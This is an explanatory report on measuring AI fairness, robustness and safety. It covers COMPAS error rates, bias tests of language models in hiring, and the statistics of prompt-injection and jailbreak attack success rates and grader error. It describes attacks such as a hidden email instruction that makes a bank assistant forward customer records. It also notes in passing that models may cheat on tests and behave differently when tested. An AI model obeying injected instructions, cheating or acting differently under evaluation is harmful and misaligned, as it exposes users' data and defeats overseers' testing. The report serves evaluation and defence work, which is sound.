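These results grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, the tool for scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. In May 2016, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which accused the tool of bias against Black defendants. The accompanying account of the method, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), compared the scores given to people in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with their arrests over the following two years. Here a "positive" is a prediction of reoffending, so someone can lose their liberty because of a false positive.

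| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| PPV: arrested again, among those rated higher-risk | 63% | 59% |
| FPR: rated higher-risk, among those not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| FNR: rated lower-risk, among those arrested again | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica relied on the bottom two rows. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that its tool had predictive parity, which is roughly what the PPV row shows. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the right test was calibration, which COMPAS also passed. Both sides could be correct about their numbers because they used different measures.

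Putting the base rates, PPVs and false negative rates into Chouldechova's identity gives false positive rates of 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, almost exactly what ProPublica reported. If the PPVs and false negative rates had been equal, the difference in base rates alone would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white rate. It was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also missed a far smaller share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants. The arithmetic therefore made some imbalance unavoidable, but not this particular one. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "higher-risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that a significant imbalance remained at the higher cutoff they preferred.

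### Choosing a measure anyway

One reply to the impossibility results is to decide which errors do the most harm and equalize their rates across groups. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives every high-risk defendant a longer sentence than every low-risk one. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk label added 12 months, ProPublica's figures would mean about 2.6 extra months for Black defendants who were never arrested again. But some tools are used to offer support to people with high scores, and the people harmed are then those wrongly rated low. The appropriate fairness measure for the same scoring formula can therefore depend on how the score is used.

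This reply seems the most useful for anyone who has to audit a real system, as long as they choose the measure before seeing the results. Otherwise, an employer could pick whichever measure its tool passes. For job applicants, the false negative rate is a natural first choice because each false negative means a suitable person loses an opportunity. The reply doesn't settle the moral disagreement, since victims of crime and wrongly jailed defendants would rank the errors differently. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

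Another reply is to question the base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending in their example as future arrest, which depends on police as well as on defendants. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups commit another crime, but police arrest 90% of those in one group and 60% of those in the other. The recorded base rates are then 36% and 24%. A tool perfectly calibrated to arrests will rate the first group 50% riskier on average, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. In that case the conflict between measures comes from the data, and the fairer response is to predict an outcome that reflects reoffending more accurately.

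Data-processing mistakes can also distort base rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff incorrectly and kept too many people who reoffended. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so including extra reoffenders does not change it. PPV is calculated from both reoffenders and non-reoffenders, so it changes with their proportions. The mistake therefore affected ProPublica's main finding, which concerned error rates, less than the company's defense, which relied on predictive values.

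Accepting approximate instead of exact equality resolves the conflict only in limited cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in a second theorem that a tool can come close to meeting all their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. With the PPV and false negative rate of the hiring example, base rates of 22% and 20% would give false positive rates of 5.6% and 5%, a difference few people would object to. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a much more accurate tool (PPV 95%, FNR 5%) would have false positive rates of 5% and about 1.3%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to under 4, but one rate is still four times the other, so whether they count as approximately equal depends on whether they are compared by difference or by ratio.

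### Small samples, missing data and overlapping groups

Even after an auditor chooses a measure, a small sample can make the result unreliable. Suppose the tool selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The impact ratio is 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule. But if the employer had chosen the 17 people at random, a gap at least this large, favoring either men or women, would have appeared about half the time. The same rates among 2,000 men and 2,000 women would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

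In large samples, by contrast, a ratio can pass the 0.8 threshold even when chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The bank in the earlier lending example approved 45% of 4,000 women and 50% of 6,000 men, a ratio of 0.90, but chance alone would produce a gap of that size only about once in a million tries. Under the EEOC's guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact when the numbers are small, and one above it may count if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice. An auditor should therefore report the number of people and a margin of error alongside the ratio.

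Chance produces even larger gaps when many groups are compared. If an unbiased tool selected people at random, at a rate of 50%, from six groups of 20, the lowest group's rate would average about 36% and the highest about 64%, for a ratio of roughly 0.56. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) overlooked this effect in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*, their test for AI agents. They compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same test. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial bias. They later proved that, with six groups, the spread would be about 2.25 times as large even with no bias.

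Fairness measures can also disagree because groups overlap. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. Men and women are each selected at a rate of 50%, as are Black and white applicants, so the impact ratios for sex and race are both 1.0. Yet white women and Black men are selected at only two-thirds the rate of the other applicants. Checking each combination of sex and race would reveal this, but the groups would be smaller, so their rates would differ more by chance.

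Employers often do not know who belongs to which group. Under the guidelines, employers should keep selection records by sex, race and ethnicity, and agencies may infer adverse impact when an employer has no records and employs unusually few people from a group. Pressure to collect such data may be weakening in the United States. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending its EEO-1 to EEO-6 workforce reports, which count workers rather than applicants but are one reason employers collect this information.

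Auditors can guess people's groups from their names, but wrong guesses usually make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose two equally large groups have selection rates of 50% and 35%, and the auditor assigns a random fifth of each group to the other. The measured rates become 47% and 38%, and their ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.81, enough to turn a failure into a pass. Names also carry information about class, education and citizenship. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave four language models résumés with names and other clues to background. The models recognized the intended Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic identities at least 98.5% of the time, but Native American identities only 48% of the time and white identities 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

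The outcome can also be missing. An employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done, so it cannot count false negatives directly. It could interview a small random sample of applicants the tool rejected, though few employers will want to pay for that. Performance reviews of the people it hired are imperfect labels, because a manager may have underrated women. A tool that copies biased labels will look accurate and may pass every test based on them. The selection rate avoids this problem because it does not use labels, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the tool chose the right people.

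### Why language models are harder to test

An auditor can count how often a screening tool answers yes or no. But a large language model (LLM) might rank résumés for one customer, write job advertisements for another and write stories for a third, so it has no single decision whose rate an auditor can measure. Most of this work also has no correct answer that would define a false positive. Testers therefore either give the model an artificial decision to make or ask it questions designed to expose stereotypes.

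Artificial decisions usually use matched pairs, a method borrowed from field experiments in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. Testing with matched pairs doesn't require base rates, so the impossibility results don't apply. The pairs test for disparate treatment, where the same record gets a different answer depending on the person's group. A model could give both applications in every pair the same answer and still select far fewer people from one group if that group's real applicants have different work histories.

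*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports such a test of 14 models. The test used 6,007 real entry-level job postings and pairs of candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name. Each model made a yes-or-no decision about a phone interview for each candidate in 24,024 complete pairs. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. In a similar test of gender with 13 models, GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

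The evidence for the "before" half of this reversal comes from a single model, and Gao and colleagues used one fixed prompt with the models' extended reasoning switched off. However, Morla and colleagues' hiring results point the same way. Where they found a reliable effect, names coded as white and male scored lowest, though the effect was small and three of their four models came from one company.

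Even here, the size of the bias depends on the measure. GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points would break the four-fifths rule only if its callback rate for white-sounding names were below about 11%. In a well-known field experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, human employers called back white-sounding names 50% more often. The gap was only 3.2 points because callbacks were rare, but the impact ratio was about 0.67. Auditors could disagree about which employer was worse, depending on whether they reported percentage points or ratios.

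The task given to the model matters at least as much. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and gave them to five mostly older models. Each model acted as a regular recruiter and as a senior HR expert, and in each role estimated a salary, listed suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The job lists tilted only slightly toward management for men. The recommendations used warmer and less assertive words for women. So the same model could look clearly biased, barely biased or biased in its choice of words, depending on which output a tester examined.

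Part of the salary gap came from the wording of the test résumés, since the male ones included words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". To isolate the effect of names and pronouns, Keita and colleagues swapped them in 300 of the résumés and kept the adjectives the same. Male names and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as the regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

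Question-based benchmarks are cheaper and more common. In one type of question, a model reads about a doctor and a secretary and has to say which of them "she" refers to. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether scores on three of these benchmarks predicted gender stereotypes in more realistic work: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The middle of three sizes of the Llama 2 model looked least biased on all three benchmarks, but it was least biased in only two of nine realistic comparisons, when random choice would average three. Results from a second family of models were similar. The models are old and the study covered only gender and occupations, but it directly tested whether benchmark scores predict bias in realistic use, which buyers need to know, and found that they did not. The realistic tasks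 did not predict each other well either.

Fairness benchmark scores remain unstable in newer models. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave two fairness benchmarks to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the same questions in 22 layouts and ran each layout five times. For example, some layouts numbered the answer choices instead of lettering them, and others asked for the reason before the answer. Layout typically explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in a model's score, depending on which score was used. Changing the layout often moved models from one end of the ranking to the other.

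Some of the most dramatic figures in that study can mislead. One model's most extreme bias score in a category was 57 times its mildest, but the two scores were 0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the ratio is huge because the milder score is close to zero. The changes in ranking are harder to dismiss, and they are consistent with earlier work. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods ranked the same models differently.

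The choice of test cases alone can decide the result. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had 11 models judge the priority of emergency calls in 15 scenarios, varying the race, gender or religious appearance of the people involved. Bias was close to zero for every model in the six scenarios that described violence in progress. All of the measured bias came from the other nine, where the threat was unclear. A company that tested only hostage situations and stabbings could report an unbiased system, and averaging over all 15 scenarios makes the bias look about 40% smaller than it is in the nine ambiguous ones. Similarly, *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) found that all 13 models it tested stereotyped more when the prompt was set in 1990 than in 2030.

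For an employer or a bank, this evidence favors testing the model on the actual job, with its own prompts and documents, in several layouts, and reporting the range of results instead of one score. Ambiguous cases deserve the most attention because they leave the model the most room to rely on a stereotype.

Even when a test finds no bias, the association may remain in the model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) examined the internal workings of several models whose weights are publicly available. It found that a user's gender, race and social class affected how the models internally represented that user's expertise, even when their answers showed no difference between groups. Altering these representations directly changed the models' answers, including in a hiring task. An association that never affects the output harms nobody, but testing outputs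 alone cannot rule out that it would affect the answer to a different prompt.

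## Why is robustness hard to measure?

A language model that looks unbiased with one set of prompts may look biased with another, and its accuracy and safety can change with conditions too. Robustness is how well a system keeps working when inputs or conditions change, by chance or through an attacker. People use the word for three different properties, and a system can have one of them while lacking the others:

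| Property | Example of a failure | Usual metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under ordinary change in data | A bank trains its lending model on city applicants, and the model makes more mistakes in the countryside | Accuracy drop, worst-group accuracy |
| Worst-case performance under small deliberate changes | Someone alters a photo of a check too slightly for a clerk to notice, and the bank's software misreads the amount | Robust accuracy |
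| Resistance to hostile instructions | A stranger's email contains a hidden instruction, and the bank's AI assistant forwards customer records | Attack success rate |

### Ordinary change in data

The accuracy drop is a model's accuracy on familiar data minus its accuracy under new conditions. Suppose the bank's lending model correctly predicts repayment for 90% of city applicants and 81% of rural ones. The drop is 9 percentage points, but some of it may arise because rural incomes are harder to predict. If a model trained on rural applicants would reach only 84%, then 6 of the 9 points come from harder cases and 3 from training the bank's model on city applicants instead.

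*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under real-world change, calls measuring the resulting drop in performance "a crucial but subtle question". The ideal baseline often requires data that nobody has, so *WILDS* uses a baseline chosen separately for each dataset. It also excludes real-world changes that caused only small drops, so its results don't indicate how often a change of setting harms performance.

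Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Suppose the lending model is right about 92% of 9,000 salaried applicants and 62% of 1,000 self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is 89%, and its worst-group accuracy is 62%. If self-employed people came to make up half of all applicants, overall accuracy would fall to 77%, even though the model was no worse for either group. As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy can't fall below 62%, whatever the mix of the two groups.

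In one task from the WILDS data, *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) measures each model's accuracy separately in five regions of the world and reports the lowest as the main result. This metric doesn't show whether a model performs poorly on groups that the testers didn't score separately.

### Deliberate changes and hostile instructions

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right even after the most harmful change within a fixed limit. Researchers use it mostly for images. If the limit is ε, an image x counts as a success only if the model gives the right answer for every altered image x′ such that

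distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

A common limit in tests of image classifiers is 8/255, which lets an attacker raise or lower each color value in each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. *RobustBench* (2020) ranks classifiers by running the same set of attacks on each, because developers' own evaluations often contain mistakes that make a model look more robust than it is.

A fixed limit makes the metric precise, but the choice of limit is disputable. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the benchmark's default setting is unrealistically strong because even simple software can detect nearly all of the altered images. A poor score might therefore overstate the danger to a system that screens its inputs, although an attacker who knew about the screening could try to evade it too.

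Text has no similar limit, since an attacker can write anything. There are two main kinds of attack on language models. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in a test that produce the forbidden result. A system that refused every request would score 0%, so the rate means little without a measure of how much legitimate work the system still does.

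### A test covers only the attacks tried

Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 images right, and testers then find changes that make it misclassify 450 of those 950. Its measured robust accuracy is 50%. A test of this kind gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The true figure could be lower, because better testers might find such changes for some of the remaining 500 images.

Tests can greatly overstate robustness, and the best-known example comes from image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defenses from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers had argued that their defenses were robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the defenses made the model's mistakes harder for standard tests to find but did not remove them. The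 researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack was 9% or less for the six, when tested without additional defenses, and 55% for the seventh.

The new tests stayed within the limits each paper had set for attackers, so the original evaluations had been too weak. Careful evaluation was possible at the time, since one of the two defenses without the flaw kept 47% accuracy and the claims in its paper held up.

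Athalye and colleagues also list ways to check the test itself, which an assurance team can ask for. If testers may change an image without limit, any classifier should fail every time, so if it still classifies some images correctly, the test is not working properly. Allowing larger changes should make attacks more successful, and testers who can see inside the model should do at least as well as testers who cannot.

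One successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but proving that the system is robust requires showing that no attack can succeed. A mathematical proof can sometimes do this for a precisely defined set of changes to the input, and Athalye and colleagues left two defenses with such proofs out of their study. But a proof that covers small changes to pixels doesn't cover a rotated photo, and nobody has a comparable way to define every email that an assistant might receive.

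Researchers found the same pattern in language models in 2025 and 2026: all 12 recent defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) proved weaker than reported, and participants in the competition described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that evaluates AI models.)

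If testers can break every system, the time they need may be more informative than whether they succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute found general ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. However, the time its testers needed rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models, Computer Weekly reports. The time needed depends on who is testing, so it is most useful for comparing systems tested by the same team. It is also a poor guide to how safe a system will be once somebody publishes a working attack.

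### Sampling error

Even with the right attacks, a limited number of trials leaves room for error. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A system that fails 1% of the time would therefore pass about one such test in twenty, and a clean result rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. A convenient shortcut is the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of trials:

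| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model. By the rule of three, the same attacks could still work in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. That rate would be a good result, but it would be too high to consider the problem solved for a browser assistant with millions of users.

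The calculation assumes that trials are independent. If testers ask 30 questions ten times each, and each question gets the same result every time, they have 30 independent trials instead of 300, and the upper limit is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. An attacker looks for the cases most likely to fail, so trials with familiar attacks, however many, can't set an upper limit on how often a new kind of attack will succeed.

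### Repeated attempts

Many attackers can try more than once. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real results usually rise more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

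| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if every attempt had a 4.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard cases. The easy cases fail within the first few attempts, and the rest rarely fail. At the extreme, a system might always fail in 1% of scenarios and never in the other 99%, so its failure rate would be 1% after both one attempt and 100. An average failure rate of 1% per attempt is therefore compatible with a rate of anywhere from 1% to 63% after 100 attempts, and an attacker who learns from each failed attempt could push it higher. Testers need to measure the effect of repeated attempts because they cannot calculate it from the average.

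They also have to choose what to count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a document describing the company's tests of the model, includes a test of prompt injection in coding work. Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without detectors that look for injected instructions:

| Model, with extended reasoning on | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
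|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with detectors | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with detectors | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |

Without detectors, 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded and 68% of scenarios were vulnerable, and either figure could be reported as the headline rate. The detectors reduced successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by 78%, but vulnerable scenarios by only 42%. The share of successful attempts matters a great deal if each failed attempt could alert the defenders, but the scenario count is a better guide to the risk if attackers can retry without consequence and need only one success.

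Anthropic describes the test as deliberately permissive, because the attacker had practiced on the same 40 scenarios and real attackers seldom get so many attempts. But the attacker had practiced against earlier Claude models, so an attacker who practiced against the newest one might do better.

The same test indicates how large the sampling error is. With extended reasoning off, another model, Sonnet 5, failed in four scenarios without detectors and seven with them. The detectors probably didn't help the attacker, so the difference is most likely due to chance. With only 40 scenarios, a gap of three or four failures between two models is weak evidence that one is more robust.

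### Grader error

Somebody has to decide whether each attack succeeded. When there are thousands of outputs, this grader is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply the idea of construct validity to attack success rates and show how grader error affects them. For one attempt per case:

reported rate = (catch rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

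The catch rate is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that it flags. Suppose the true failure rate is 2%, and a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of safe outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are failures, and the grader catches 180 of them. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 safe outputs. The reported failure rate is 474 out of 10,000, or 4.7%, and 62% of the reported failures are false alarms.

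A grader like this also makes progress hard to see. If the developer halves the true failure rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 4.7% to 3.9%. Testers can correct for the errors by rearranging the formula:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (4.74 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 2%. But the correction depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If testers thought it was 4% instead of 3%, they would estimate the true failure rate at 0.9%, and if they thought it was 2%, they would get 3.1%. When failures are rare, it is usually safer for people to check every output that the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes. *The Attacker Moves Second* manually verified all its attacks to make sure they weren't exploiting weaknesses in the scoring.

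Grader errors can distort comparisons between systems even more, because a grader can make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true failure rate of 50%, and the grader correctly labels 80% of the outputs from each. On one system, the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe outputs, so it reports a failure rate of 60%. On the other, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe outputs, so it reports 46%. The results therefore show a gap of 14 percentage points between two equally vulnerable systems.

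Changing the grader can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based grader. With a ChatGPT-based grader, the rate was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must validly measure its quantity. They liken a common mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Such a trial would not show which drug was better, however many patients took part.

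A published comparison of two jailbreak methods reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the rates were not comparable. The researchers had allowed one method 392 responses to each harmful request, where in principle a single success was enough to count, and had judged the other on one response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time.

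Chouldechova and colleagues then tested an older model, Llama 2, without any jailbreak method and got a success rate of 83% with 50 attempts per request. The best of 17 methods in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent effectiveness of the sophisticated methods may have come from the number of attempts.

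Tests also differ in what counts as a forbidden result. In the study of 17 methods, the "harmful" requests included a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests in the study's political category would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, possibly in seven, and not in two. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

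Even when the forbidden results are clear, an average can combine trivial and serious ones. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average attack success rate of 57% across five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%. It would have been almost 100% if all five tasks had been equally easy, so at least one must have remained fairly hard. A buyer would need the rate for each task to know whether the hard tasks were the dangerous ones.

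Measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attacks. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for that model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time on tasks set aside for the final test. The model is now old, but the increase is a reason for caution about any low attack success rate from a test that was not adapted to the system.

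Settings make a large difference too. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt. After 200 attempts, it was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Two reports from the same company can also give different figures for the same model. Opus 5's original system card put its attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark at 2.0%, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 put Opus 5's rate at 4.8%. By then, the test set had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the results reflected for the first time the product's practice of passing some blocked requests to an older model. The 4.8% is therefore not directly comparable with a rival's score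 on the earlier set.

To make comparison possible, a report would have to include at least the following:

| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Goals | Which forbidden results the testers tried to produce, how serious each is, and the success rate for each |
| Attackers | Their skill, time and knowledge of the system, and whether they adapted their attacks to it |
| Attempts | The number per scenario, what counts as success, and the rate after one attempt and after many |
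| Grader | Who or what judged the outputs, with the catch rate and false alarm rate for each system |
| Settings | The model version, its tools, its reasoning setting, and which safeguards were on |
| Sample | The number of distinct scenarios, and a margin of error |
| Usefulness | How much legitimate work the system completed under the same settings |

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the goals and reporting grader errors for each system; the other items follow from the cases above. Two reports will rarely match on every row, so a buyer choosing between two systems should generally have one team test both.

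Even a shared test can favor one system. Gray Swan's benchmark consists of attacks developed in competitions against particular models. Anthropic explains that those models typically do worse on it because the attacks often suit their weaknesses. It now reports results only for models that the competitions did not target. In its system card, Anthropic also compares Claude models without special protection against prompt injection to other companies' public services, which may include extra safeguards.

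### Drift after deployment

A test measures a system at one time, but the people who use the system and the world around it keep changing. This is called drift, and it can affect the data a model receives or the relationship between that data and the outcome the model predicts. For example, a bank that uses a model to assess loan applications may start to attract poorer applicants, or a recession may make the same applicants less likely to repay. The bank can detect the first change from application forms, but it can detect the second only from what happens to the loans.

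*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and 87 papers to identify what makes monitoring difficult. One barrier is that the correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Workshop participants also wanted clearer baselines and "deviation thresholds", levels of change that should lead to a review or repair.

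While it waits for repayment data, the bank can monitor its applicants. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current share of applicants in each band, a, with the share when they built the model, b:

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − b) × ln(a / b)

Suppose low, middle and high earners made up 30%, 50% and 20% of applicants when the bank built the model and now make up 45%, 45% and 10%. The PSI is 0.061 + 0.005 + 0.069, or about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 deserves a closer look, and a higher value indicates a major change. The index does not measure harm, however. The model may work just as well for the new applicants, and a model can become much less accurate even while its PSI stays near zero.

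Checking a sample of the model's answers is more direct when people can quickly tell whether an answer is right. Suppose the bank uses a model that reads incomes from payslips with a baseline accuracy of 90%, and staff check 100 random answers each week. The weekly result would usually vary between 84% and 96% by chance, so staff would miss a real fall to 87% in most weeks. With 1,000 checks, the usual range would be about 88% to 92%, and staff would probably notice the fall. Alert thresholds at the edges of either range would still cause two or three false alarms a year. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who called recording uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

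Attack success rates are harder to monitor than accuracy because the bank can count only the attacks it notices. If its detectors flag 500 attempts on its AI assistant and five succeed, the success rate among flagged attempts is 1%, but that figure excludes successful attacks that the detectors missed. The bank can supplement these figures by repeating its original tests on a schedule and adding new attacks each time, though some models behave differently when they are tested.

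An organization should repeat its robustness tests whenever a vendor updates the model, since a small change can alter what a test measures. Gray Swan labeled some of its runs on Claude models "without thinking", meaning that extended reasoning was off. After Anthropic had published the results, Gray Swan found that a new default had turned reasoning on whenever testers did not set it explicitly.

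## Which safety indicators do frontier developers track?

Attack success rates are only one of the safety figures that frontier developers publish. A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Besides system cards, some of these companies publish risk reports, in which they judge how dangerous their models are overall. They and outside testers rely mainly on these indicators:

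| Indicator | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon | Once models get nearly everything right, the test can't rule anything out |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time | Few test tasks are long enough for the best models |
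| Harmful compliance and needless refusal | Harmful requests fulfilled ÷ harmful requests, and legitimate requests refused ÷ legitimate requests | A developer can improve either one by worsening the other |
| False-answer rate | Wrong answers ÷ questions the model did not get right | It ignores how much the model knows |
| Cheating rate | Runs in which the model cheated ÷ all runs | Testers define and detect cheating differently |
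| Incidents in real use | Harmful events outside tests | The count depends on how hard people look |

Dangerous-capability tests and the time horizon measure what a model can do, while the other indicators measure how it behaves. Even a weak model can make up facts or cheat.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of a metric or capability at which a developer has committed to act, such as by adding safeguards, protecting the model better against theft, or holding back its release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy with such thresholds.

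Some capabilities are too dangerous to test directly. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Nobody will run that experiment, so the developer substitutes an exam on laboratory problems. Its experts decide that a model scoring below 50% could not plausibly give such help. The developer might then respond to different scores like this:

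- At 35%, it rules out the capability and releases the model with ordinary safeguards.
- At 48%, it investigates further, because better prompts or tools might add another ten points.
- At 70%, it either runs a more realistic and expensive test or acts as if the model had crossed the threshold. The score alone doesn't prove that it has, since passing an exam is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

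The exam is therefore better at ruling out danger than at confirming it, and it can rule out danger only while models score poorly. A score of 97% provides no reassurance, and the exam can hardly distinguish a model that scores this high from a much more dangerous successor, a problem researchers call saturation.

### Judgment in place of tests

Saturation is already a problem for thresholds on AI research, which address the fear that a model could automate building its successors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

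Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, METR (2026) judged it substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with verifiable results. METR based this judgment mainly on one task, a variant of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and a researcher interview. METR also thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. For a fuller view, it referred readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much more internal information.

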